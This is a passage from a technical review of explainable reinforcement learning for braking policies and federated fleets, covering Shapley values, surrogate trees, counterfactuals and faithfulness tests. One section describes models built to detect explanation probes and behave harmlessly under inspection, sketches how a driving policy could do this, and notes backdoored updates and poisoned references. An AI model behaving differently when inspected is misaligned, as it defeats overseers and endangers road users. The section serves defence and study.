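An input can explain a policy's action without mattering for its success. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with a car at a junction where the left and right turns lead to the destination by equally short routes. The car turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it does not. The sign fully accounts for the left turn, but the car would have done just as well without seeing it.

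Their framework is called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. In a longer treatment, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things that an explanation can be about:

- *Behaviour* is what the policy does in a state, such as the probability that it brakes.
- The *outcome* is the return that the car can expect from acting that way.
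- The *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the car's value function or by an observer.

The 2025 version of the example has two junctions. At the first, the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right, although a left turn would be just as good. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles" and the car turns left. A right turn there would take it off the map and end the trip. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10. SVERL compares the car with and without the sign's information, and gives each of the sign's two inputs, direction and distance, a share of the difference. The shares are always equal here because either input is enough to tell the junctions apart.

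| Share of each input | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, knowing the sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, but the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, a car that guessed would earn 4 on average instead of 9. The predicted return starts at 8.5, the average over both junctions. The first sign lowers it to 8, and the second raises it to 9.

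For the braking policy, the three answers differ most when a crash is unavoidable. At a gap of 4 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, full braking at 12 m/s² still ends in a collision at 2 m/s. The short gap explains why the car brakes so hard and why its value function predicts a low return. It contributes little to the outcome, because the car collides whatever it does and the penalty in this example is −100 at any speed. An explanation of the return therefore cannot show that braking cut the impact speed from 10 m/s to 2 m/s, which would matter a great deal to an investigator.

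Some earlier studies applied SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, to a value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that this explains only the function's prediction. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function gives 0 for every position and SHAP gives every square zero credit, even the two opposing marks that force the player to block. Likewise, SHAP applied to the critic of a DDPG braking policy would show which inputs change the critic's estimate, but not which inputs keep the car from crashing.

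### Dividing a decision among the inputs

The Shapley value can divide credit for a decision among inputs just as it can divide credit for a policy among cars. Let $v(C)$ be the probability of braking when the policy knows only the inputs in the set $C$. With $n$ inputs in the full set $F$, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big).$$

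The bracketed term on the right is the change from adding input $i$ to the inputs already known. The fraction weights these changes so that every possible order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

Suppose the car brakes with a probability of 0.20 when its policy is given neither the gap nor the closing speed, 0.50 when given only the gap, 0.40 when given only the closing speed and 0.90 when given both. The gap adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The closing speed adds 0.20 or 0.40, so its share is 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

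Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets a short list of fairness conditions. These include that the shares add up to the total, that inputs with equal effects get equal shares, and that an input with no effect gets nothing. However, the shares don't show how inputs work together. The gap alone adds 0.30, the closing speed alone adds 0.20, and another 0.20 appears only when the policy has both. The rule splits that joint effect evenly between the two inputs.

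To explain the outcome, SVERL limits which features the policy can use only in the state being examined, and the policy uses all features in every other state. Suppose braking leads to an expected return of 80 and coasting to −20. With a braking probability of $p$, the expected return is $80p-20(1-p)$, so the four probabilities give returns of 0, 30, 20 and 70. The gap's share is then 40 and the closing speed's is 30. If coasting also led to 80, both shares would be zero, but the shares for behaviour would still be 0.40 and 0.30.

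Real braking policies choose from a continuous range of accelerations, so the probability of any exact value is zero. Beechey and colleagues therefore divide the average action instead of a probability, so the shares are in m/s². They work out the theory but give no example, because that would require estimating how often the car is in each of infinitely many states.

### What "unknown" means

A neural network needs a number for every input, so someone has to choose a value to replace any unknown input, and the explanation depends on that choice. If the car in the road-sign example used only the direction and guessed whenever the direction was missing, the direction would get all 5 points at the second junction and the distance would get none.

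The *marginal* method, which SHAP uses, fills in the missing inputs with values from driving records, regardless of the known inputs. The *conditional* method uses only values from moments in the records when the known inputs were the same as they are now.

Suppose the records contain two equally common situations: a gap of 10 m with a closing speed of 6 m/s, and a gap of 40 m with a closing speed of zero. The policy does not use the gap and brakes by 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of closing speed. It brakes at 3 m/s² in the first situation and 1.5 m/s² on average, so the difference to be explained is 1.5 m/s². The marginal method attributes all of this difference to the closing speed. The conditional method attributes 0.75 m/s² to each input, because a gap of 10 m always occurs with a closing speed of 6 m/s in these records, so the braking can be predicted from the gap alone.

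The marginal answer describes the calculation correctly, since changing only the gap would not change the braking. But the method runs the policy on combinations of inputs that never occurred. If the state includes both cars' speeds as well as the closing speed, the three values can be inconsistent, and a network's response to an impossible state means little. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method for this reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly, so it rarely matters in practice that the marginal method gives unused inputs a share of zero. An investigator who suspects a faulty distance sensor should still be careful with conditional shares, because they can assign influence to an input that the policy ignores.

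### Why two cars explain the same policy differently

Both methods compare a decision with the policy's average behaviour over a set of driving records. In a federated fleet, every car has different records.

For example, the linear braking policy with $\theta_1=0.1$, $\theta_2=0.5$ and a target gap of 20 m brakes at $0.5\,c-0.1\,(d-20)$ m/s² when the gap is $d$ and the closing speed is $c$. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, every car with this policy brakes at 2.5 m/s². In a city car whose gaps average 10 m, 20 m is a long gap, and its share of the braking is −1.0 m/s². In a motorway car whose gaps average 40 m, 20 m is a short gap, and its share is +2.0 m/s². If the average closing speed is zero in both cars, the share for closing speed is 2.5 m/s² in each. The shares add up to the same 2.5 m/s² of braking only when each car's average is included, because the city car brakes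 at 1.0 m/s² on average and the motorway car accelerates at 2.0 m/s². Correct calculations therefore show that the same gap made the city car brake less and the motorway car brake more.

*Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues, 2022) reports such a contradiction with US census data. Two parties jointly trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and one of them held 90% of the high earners' records. For the same person and the same prediction, marital status counted towards a high income in one party's SHAP explanation and equally strongly against it in the other's. The researchers hand-picked this case and chose the uneven split to provoke the contradiction. Their training scheme is also related to federated learning but differs from it, because the parties share transformed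 data instead of model updates.

The remedy was a common reference point, the median of a set of synthetic records that both parties held. It removed the contradiction, and in broader tests on several datasets it reduced the average disagreement by a factor of at least 1.75. A manufacturer could give every car the same set of simulated driving states. The cars' explanations would then agree, but they would depend on which states the manufacturer chose. If the set were mostly motorway driving, every car would give the same explanation as a car driven mainly on motorways.

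### The cost of Shapley values

An exact calculation needs $v(C)$ for every subset of the $n$ inputs, and each value is an average over all states. The amount of computation therefore grows with $2^n$ times the number of states. The eight numbers in the motorway study's braking state have only 256 subsets, but 36 inputs have about 69 billion.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the shares instead. Their method, FastSVERL, trains one network to estimate $v(C)$ from partial inputs and another to output the Shapley values directly. They tested it mainly on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the average squared error fell below 0.01. In versions with 24 to 36 inputs, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million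 training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. The accuracy of the estimates in these larger versions is unknown because nobody can compute the exact answers. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples halved the total training time in the small game.

Federated training makes the policy harder to explain because the policy changes in every round. Beechey and Şimşek trained an explanation network alongside a changing policy. When the policy improved quickly, the network's error rose sharply with one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty. They also tried to explain a finished policy using only data from earlier versions. Reweighting the old data helped, but fresh data from the finished policy gave better results.

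For the braking task, the main obstacle is the lack of matching moments, not the number of subsets. The conditional method needs other moments with the same gap, but hardly any two recorded moments match exactly in a continuous state space. Beechey and Şimşek left continuous states as an open problem and ran tests only on games with a fixed list of actions.

### Imitating the policy with a decision tree

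Shapley values explain one decision at a time. A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the whole policy, most often a decision tree with rules such as "if the gap is below 15 m and the closing speed is above 3 m/s, brake hard". Developers build one in four steps, a process called *policy distillation*:

1. They let the trained policy drive, usually in a simulator.
2. They record every state together with the action that the policy chose.
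3. They fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.
4. They measure how often the tree and the policy choose the same action in states kept out of step 3.

A high agreement rate between the tree and the policy can be misleading. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. A tree that agrees with the policy on 99.9% of them still differs on 36, which add up to 3.6 seconds of driving, long enough for an entire emergency stop. Fitting a tree to ordinary driving makes errors in emergencies more likely, because emergencies are rare and matching the policy in them barely raises the agreement rate.

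VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, counters this in two ways, as Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, explain. A tree that makes a small mistake can drift into states that the original policy never visits, where it has learned nothing. VIPER therefore also lets the tree drive, records what the policy would have done in the states it reaches and adds these to the training data. It also weights each mistake by its cost,

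$$\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,\hat\pi(s)),$$

where $\hat\pi(s)$ is the tree's action. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recorded states are ordinary, with a cost of 0.5 per mistake, and ten are emergencies, with a cost of 80. A tree that gets every emergency wrong agrees with the policy 99% of the time, but its mistakes cost 800. One that gets 100 ordinary states wrong agrees only 90% of the time, at a cost of 50. VIPER prefers the second tree. The weighting works only if $Q$ is accurate in emergencies, where the policy also has the least experience.

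A tree is a finite list of comparisons, so a program can check it exhaustively, which is much harder with a neural network. But people cannot always read it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees fitted to 100,000 state-action pairs with 50 inputs. At a depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 decision points. An investigator can follow the path behind one action, which has at most 15 comparisons, but nobody will grasp the whole tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) offers ways to prune such trees after distillation. A smaller tree is easier to read but can represent fewer exceptions.

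In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared trees with two kinds of linear formula on three games. In two of them, trees earned almost the same return as the policies they imitated. In LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, the results depended on the policy. A tree fitted to a deep Q-network chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the inputs into action probabilities, agreed with the network in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy. But a surrogate that earns twice as much as the original is suspect as an explanation, because it must be doing something the original does not.

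Al-Tamari and Kadour addressed the shortage of rare states while recording a policy that balances a pole on a cart. They added random noise to its actions to force it into near-failures and capture how it recovered. A tree of depth 7 then kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes. An extra input combining the pole's angle and its speed of rotation helped, because each branch of an ordinary tree tests only one input. For the braking policy, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, $c^2/(2d)$, could serve as the combined input.

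The tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the original policy made small, smooth corrections. Its depth of 7 limited it to at most 128 leaves, and so to at most 128 levels of force. Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swung about 0.5 radians to either side, which must be an error, since the task ends in failure at 0.21. A braking tree could similarly alternate between hard and gentle braking where the real car slows smoothly. It would then explain roughly when the car brakes but not how the braking feels to a passenger.

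Camera input is a bigger problem than smoothness. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that VIPER does not scale well to states with many inputs or to continuous control. Even if it did, a tree that splits on the brightness of single pixels would not be readable.

### What would have happened otherwise

People who ask why a car did something often have an alternative in mind. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have had to be different for the policy to act differently. Suppose the policy brakes at $c^2/(2d)$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m, it brakes at 2.5 m/s². It would have braked at 4 m/s² if the gap had been 12.5 m, or if the closing speed had been 12.6 m/s. There are usually many such counterfactuals, and some describe situations that could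 not have arisen. *RACCER* (2023) aims for counterfactuals that the agent can reach. Its user study used a simple grid world.

After a crash, it is more useful to ask which actions would have prevented it. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method that generates alternative sequences of actions to answer this question. One of its two test environments is a simulated motorway, where the failure being explained is a collision with another vehicle. Such an explanation could show that the car would have avoided the crash by slowing down two seconds earlier, even though no action in the last second would have helped.

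*Contrastive* explanations compare the chosen action with one particular alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a tool built for a driving agent on the same kind of simulated motorway. In each state, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it drive on for seven steps and shows the result beside the actual outcome. The difference might not have time to appear in fewer steps, and later decisions would obscure it if there were more.

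The second-best action is a natural alternative to compare with the chosen one when the agent has five options, such as changing lanes or slowing down. This comparison is useless for a policy that can choose any braking rate, because the second-best action to braking at 2.50 m/s² may be braking at 2.51 m/s². The developer or investigator would have to choose a meaningful alternative, such as full braking.

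*Lookahead* explanations follow several possible futures. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, draw 100 actions from the policy in the current state, simulate each distinct action and repeat this from each resulting state, three levels deep. Their policy controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. In one test, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane just beyond the range of the sensors. The sensor readings looked normal, so SHAP did not reveal the problem. The lookahead tree showed that the policy's choice would lead to longer waits than an alternative, and the system advised the operator to intervene.

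This worked because the simulator contained the stationary vehicle that the sensors missed. A car that builds its simulation from its own sensors would leave out any vehicle those sensors missed. Lookahead is also harder for driving. Three levels cover up to 15 seconds for the traffic lights, which change at most every five seconds, but only 0.3 seconds for a car that decides ten times a second. Looking two seconds ahead with three options per decision would mean about 3.5 billion branches. Holding each option for half a second would reduce that to 81, but the tree could then miss short, sharp braking.

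### Which goal decided the matter

Most driving rewards combine several aims. *Reward decomposition* keeps them apart, so that a car learns a separate $Q$ for each part of the reward and adds them up to choose an action. Suppose a car expects the following returns from two ways of braking:

| Part of the reward | Brake gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | −4 | −1 |
| Comfort | −1 | −6 |
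| Progress | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

Splitting the expected return into safety, comfort and progress can show that a car brakes gently because the gains in comfort and progress outweigh the added safety of braking hard. A developer who sees this can increase the penalty for collisions. An investigator learns that the car's estimate included some risk of collision and that the reward made the risk worth taking. Shapley values would only show how much the gap and the closing speed contributed to the decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when each part of the return is due, for example whether the risk of collision lies one second ahead or five.

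These figures are predictions, so they can be wrong, as any value function can. The method also cannot reveal an aim that the reward leaves out. For example, *DriveZero* (2026) presents a driving policy whose reward is the exact sum of eight parts, none of which is for traffic-light violations. If the car ran a red light, a breakdown of its expected reward would contain no entry for the light.

The way *DriveZero* splits lost reward among its scores is also partly a convention. The reward multiplies six scores, including comfort, speeding and time to collision, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. If two scores are 0.5 and the other four are 1, the product is 0.25. The multiplication doesn't determine how much of the missing 0.75 is due to each score, so the designers use a fixed rule to divide it.

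### Choosing which moments to show

A *policy summary* shows a few short clips of the policy at work instead of explaining a decision. The difficulty is choosing them, because most driving is uneventful. A method called HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the best and the worst available action. On an empty road, the best action might be worth 85 and the worst 84, so $I=1$. Just behind a braking lorry, the values might be 80 and −20, so $I=100$. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes summaries drawn from 2,000 simulated motorway drives, with bars beside each clip that show the parts of the expected reward.

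The ranking depends on the policy's own $Q$, so it misses situations that the policy has never learned are dangerous. The policy gives all actions in those situations a similar value, which keeps them out of the summary. The clips therefore show a rider how the car handles the dangers the policy has learned. To find the others, a developer would need to choose some clips by a measure that does not come from the policy, such as the smallest gap in each drive.

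The methods serve different people:

| Method | Developer | Rider | Crash investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Does the policy rely on an input that it should ignore? | Which reading made the car brake just now? | Which readings increased or reduced the braking before the crash? |
| Surrogate tree | Which rules roughly describe the policy? | Too technical for most riders | Which rule applied, provided that the tree and the policy agree in this state? |
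| Counterfactual | How small a change in the inputs alters the action? | Would the car have stopped if I had been closer? | Which earlier actions would have prevented the crash? |
| Contrastive or lookahead | Does a rejected action lead to a better result? | Why did the car not change lanes? | What would probably have followed from full braking? |
| Reward decomposition | Does one aim outweigh safety? | Did the car brake for safety or for comfort? | Did the car expect a collision and accept the risk? |
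| Policy summary | Where do the policy's choices matter most? | How does the car handle difficult moments? | How did the policy act in similar situations? |

Combining methods may work better than using one alone. In two studies by Amitai and colleagues, people judged a driving agent's priorities more accurately when they saw both COViz and the reward bars than when they saw only one.

### Tests on driving policies and on federated ones

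Several of these methods have been applied to driving tasks. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the closest match to the braking example, a car-following experiment by Cui and colleagues. The policy took as inputs the distance to the car ahead and the two cars' velocities, and could slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. SHAP showed how much each input influenced the choice. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) lists a study by Liessner and colleagues, who applied SHAP to a DDPG policy that controls a car's speed. Beechey and colleagues include that study among those that treat the inputs as independent, which is a poor assumption in traffic, where gaps and speeds rise and fall together.

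COViz, ACTER, reward decomposition and policy summaries have all been tested on simulated motorways. The lookahead method has been tried on traffic lights, and the 2026 tree studies that reported performance figures used games and a pole-balancing task.

None of these studies explains a driving policy trained by federated reinforcement learning, and there seems to be no published study that does. Rjoub and colleagues use explanations to help choose which vehicles train. Evidence is thin even for models trained on labelled data. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, found no federated version of SHAP for data spread over several centres. It also reports that little research has examined whether federated training changes a model's explanations.

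A fleet could keep a log like the one *XAI FL-IDS* (2026) describes for detecting network intrusions. In that federated system, each client stores the SHAP values of its predictions along with its identity and the training round number. The server does the same for the shared model on a common test set. A crash investigator could use such a log to look for the round in which the policy began to rely less on the gap.

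The server can still run the finished policy after federated training, so every method described here could in principle work on it. But the server has no driving records, which it would need as a comparison for Shapley values and as training data for surrogates. Cars could compute Shapley values from their own records, but the results would differ from car to car for the reasons above. Each car could also fit a tree, but the server could not average the weights of trees with different branches because they have none in common. Using a simulator avoids both problems, though the explanations would cover only the situations it can produce.

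The server may not hold the complete policy. If each car normalises its inputs with its own averages, as Pang and colleagues propose, the shared weights alone do not explain how any particular car brakes. An investigator would also need the averages the car was using when it crashed.

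## Checking whether the explanations are faithful, consistent and useful

Some explanation methods produce convincing pictures whatever the model has learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes methods that gave similar explanations for a trained image-recognition network and for one with random weights. An explanation of a driving policy therefore needs supporting evidence. A crash investigator needs it to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the policy computed. Comparing cars also requires *consistency*, so that a difference between two explanations reflects a real difference between the cars. An explanation is *useful* only if it helps people, for example to decide when to rely on the car. A decision tree with 1,800 decision points may be faithful but is no use to a rider, and explanations that are consistent across a whole fleet can still be wrong.

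### Removing inputs one at a time

The *deletion* test removes a policy's inputs in the order of importance that the explanation gives them. After each removal, the tester records how strongly the policy still favours its original action. The *insertion* test starts with every input removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is right, support for the action falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second. The score is the average support over the steps,

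$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the support after $t$ removals or restorations. A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as signs of faithfulness, as *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) explains.

The example car brakes with a probability of 0.90 when its policy has both the gap and the closing speed, 0.50 with only the gap, 0.40 with only the closing speed and 0.20 with neither. The gap has the larger Shapley value. Deleting the gap and then the closing speed gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20, which average 0.50, while the opposite order averages 0.53. In the insertion test, the Shapley order scores 0.53 and the opposite order 0.50. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion, so the Shapley order does better on both tests.

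Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of them are easy to compare in the braking example. *Sufficiency* measures how much support the action loses when the policy keeps only the inputs that the explanation names, and a small loss is good. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much support it loses when only those inputs are removed, and a large loss is good. Suppose the car measures the gap by both radar and camera, and either reading alone is as good as both.

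| Input named by the explanation | Loss if the policy keeps only this input | Loss if the policy lacks only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Gap measured by radar | 0.40 | 0 |
| Closing speed | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The radar reading is the better explanation when judged by sufficiency, but it is worthless when judged by comprehensiveness because the camera can substitute for it. An investigator who wants to know whether a radar fault changed the braking needs the comprehensiveness test. Sufficiency is more relevant to whether the radar reading alone would have made the car brake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. An assessor should also settle that choice before seeing any scores, or a manufacturer could pick the test that makes its explanations look best.

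### Adapting the tests to a policy

Removing an input means replacing it with another value. Many Atari video games have a mostly black background, so painting part of the screen black roughly deletes what was there. A gap has no such neutral value, because a gap of zero means the cars are touching. The linear policy that brakes at $0.5\,c-0.1\,(d-20)$ m/s², where $c$ is the closing speed and $d$ the gap, brakes at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s. The braking rises to 4.5 m/s² if the tester replaces the gap with 0 m, and falls to 0.5 m/s² if the replacement is 40 m. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) uses a separate reference value for each environment.

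*Poly-CAM* (2022), a paper on image recognition, warns that both tests tend to create unnatural images and concludes that inspecting the explanation by eye remains the gold standard. That conclusion is hard to accept because explanations of random networks can also look coherent.

The tester also has to decide how to measure support for an action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the insertion test on agents that play four Atari games. Such an agent outputs a $Q$ for each action, which combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. Suppose that behind a braking lorry, braking is worth 80 and coasting −20, and that on an empty road they are worth 84 and 85. Deleting the lorry from the input changes the $Q$ of braking by only 4, which suggests that the lorry hardly matters. But braking goes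 from being worth 100 more than coasting to being worth 1 less. Huber and colleagues therefore measured $Q$ and the advantage separately, and the performance of the five explanation methods they compared differed considerably between the two measures.

They also ran a check that needs no ranking of inputs, replacing the agent's learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful explanation should then change a great deal. One method designed for reinforcement learning, Noise Sensitivity, depended little on the output layer, although that layer turns what the network has detected into values for the actions. The explanations from LIME also stayed very similar by one of three similarity measures. A method that passes this check may still be unfaithful.

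### Testing an explanation by changing the world

Most explanations in these tests are *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision. People then interpret these highlights to explain what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. Only three of these came with further experimental evidence.

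Atrey and colleagues tested such stories by changing the game itself instead of blurring pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good player opens a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the wall sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlight did not move with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. When the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlights stayed much the same. A third story, that the agent pays more attention to enemies when they are close, also failed, because moving enemies nearer or further away barely changed the maps.

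The experiments cover two simple games and one type of agent. Huber and colleagues also object that people still have to inspect the maps by hand to form and check each hypothesis. This makes the approach slow for comparing many methods, but it is practical for an investigator explaining a single crash. If the map highlights the brake lights of the lorry ahead, the investigator can rerun the scene in a simulator with the lights off and the lorry slowing as before. If the car brakes just as hard, the lights were not necessary for its response.

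A similar experiment would help with the car-following study by Cui and colleagues, in which SHAP attributed little influence on the policy to the sideways speeds of the two cars. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* suggests that developers could therefore leave these inputs out. Retraining the policy without them would test this, provided that the test scenarios include a car cutting in, because an input with little influence on average can still decide the outcome in a rare emergency.

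### Explanations that hide what a model does

A model can also be built to deceive its inspectors. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods query a model on artificially altered inputs. They combined a biased rule $f$, a harmless rule $\psi$ and a detector that tells real inputs from altered ones:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

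The model follows the biased rule on real cases, but when LIME or SHAP probes it, most of its answers come from the harmless rule. The researchers tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants, with a biased rule that used only race or gender. With one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first in 100%, 100% and 91% of test cases respectively. The attack worked less well against SHAP, where it removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases with one decoy, but only in 67% and 71% with two decoys on the first two datasets. Disguising the model against SHAP also made it follow the biased rule less closely, matching it on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

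The attack depends on detecting the altered copies of the state that LIME generates, which could be easy for a driving policy. LIME alters each number separately, so if the state contains both cars' speeds and the closing speed, the closing speed in nearly all the copies will not match the difference between the two cars' speeds. A policy could check this with one subtraction, then brake sensibly when the numbers are inconsistent and late on real roads.

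The attacker in this scenario supplies the finished model, so the most likely attacker would be a manufacturer that wants to pass an inspection. Someone who controlled only a car would have to insert the disguise into the shared policy through the car's updates, as with a backdoor. An inspector can make it harder for the model to detect a test by altering inputs only in combinations that could occur on a road, or can avoid the problem by changing the scene in a simulator and watching how the car responds. Using several explanation methods also helps somewhat, since a disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the experiment on criminal defendants with the aim of foiling such attacks.

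An explanation can mislead even without an attacker if it does not come from the policy. *Safety Implications* reports a trial of Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, on six driving clips. In one clip, a car was turning right, but the question asked why it was turning left. The model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another, a car drove through a red light, and the model answered that the light had turned green. The trial was small, and some of its questions were deliberately misleading. But the model received only the video and the question, so even its correct answers were guesses about why the policy acted as it did.

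### Measuring disagreement between cars

*Explanation drift* is disagreement between clients about which inputs matter for the same kind of output. The usual measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ and $Q$ are two lists of shares that each add up to 1, and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical lists and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.69$, when the lists have no input in common. Suppose the gap has 33% of the influence and the closing speed 67% in a car on dry roads, while the gap has 60% and the closing speed 40% in a car on ice. The average is 46.5% for the gap and 53.5% for the closing speed. The divergence is 0.037, which is small even though the more influential input differs between the two cars.

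Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, present a method called xFedAlign that reduces this disagreement during training. It adds four steps to ordinary federated averaging:

1. Each client trains a small surrogate of the shared model on its own data.
2. The client uses integrated gradients to work out each input's share in the surrogate's output, averages the shares for each class and keeps the largest. For images of handwritten digits, it keeps 128 of 784 pixels. It then adds random noise for privacy and sends the result, about 2.9 kB per round, to the server.
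3. The server takes the median of each share across the clients and rescales the medians to add up to 1. This is the common reference.
4. The server sends the reference back, and each client adjusts its surrogate to bring its own shares closer to it.

Step 4 changes only the surrogate. The shared model keeps the same weights and relies on the same inputs, so its accuracy does not fall. However, the clients' explanations can converge even though the model they explain has not changed.

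Wasif and colleagues tested the method with eight clients on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The results below are for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, split unevenly so that some clients hold most of the examples of a digit.

| Method | Accuracy | Drift (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without explanations | 0.930 | – | – | – |
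| Each client explains separately | 0.927 | 0.110 | 0.337 | 0.737 |
| Server averages the explanations | 0.930 | 0.159 | 0.288 | 0.747 |
| Interpretable model | 0.449 | 0.300 | 0.126 | 0.425 |
| xFedAlign | 0.930 | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.843 |

Drift fell from 0.110 to 0.076 with no loss of accuracy, and the deletion and insertion scores also improved. However, the drift figures are not strictly comparable, because xFedAlign is measured against the reference towards which it pushes its surrogates, while clients that explain separately are measured against their plain average. The interpretable model's deletion score, the best in the table, is also misleading. Deletion scores average the model's confidence in its answer, and lower is better, so a model that was never confident scores well regardless of the quality of its explanation.

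The alignment in step 4 seems to reduce drift less than the noise in step 2 does. In further runs on MNIST, switching off the alignment raised the drift from 0.084 to 0.093, while switching off the noise raised it to 0.133. Wasif and colleagues suggest that mild noise smooths out the clients' peculiarities. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and if the shares add up to 1 as described, the 128 largest average less than 0.008. Noise that large would obscure them, and it is unclear what the common reference would then contain.

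Results on the other data vary. On unevenly split census data, drift fell from 0.059 to 0.004, but on small colour photographs it hardly changed (0.028 against 0.027). In an additional test on credit-card fraud, drift was slightly higher with xFedAlign than when clients explained separately. Some accuracy figures are also odd. On unevenly split German credit data, xFedAlign reached 0.725 and FedAvg only 0.315. A model that called every applicant a good risk would score about 0.70, because about 70% of them are. The alignment does not change the shared model, so it can hardly explain the gap between xFedAlign and FedAvg, and the FedAvg runs probably went wrong.

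The method would need further work before a fleet could use it. Wasif and colleagues did not test it on a driving policy. xFedAlign explains choices between classes, and the paper leaves continuous outputs, such as a braking rate, to future work. Clients also send their shares through secure aggregation, which in its plain form would hide the individual values the server needs to compute a median.

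Hostile clients can poison the common reference by exaggerating the share of an input they choose. When 20% of clients did this, under 2% of the top 128 pixels changed with xFedAlign, compared with about 38% under each of the other methods. With xFedAlign, the figure rose to 21% when 30% of clients were hostile and to 38%, the same as for the other methods, when 40% were. If a manufacturer selected cars by how well their explanations agreed with the reference, a hostile group of that size could shift the standard in its favour.

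### When disagreement is a fault

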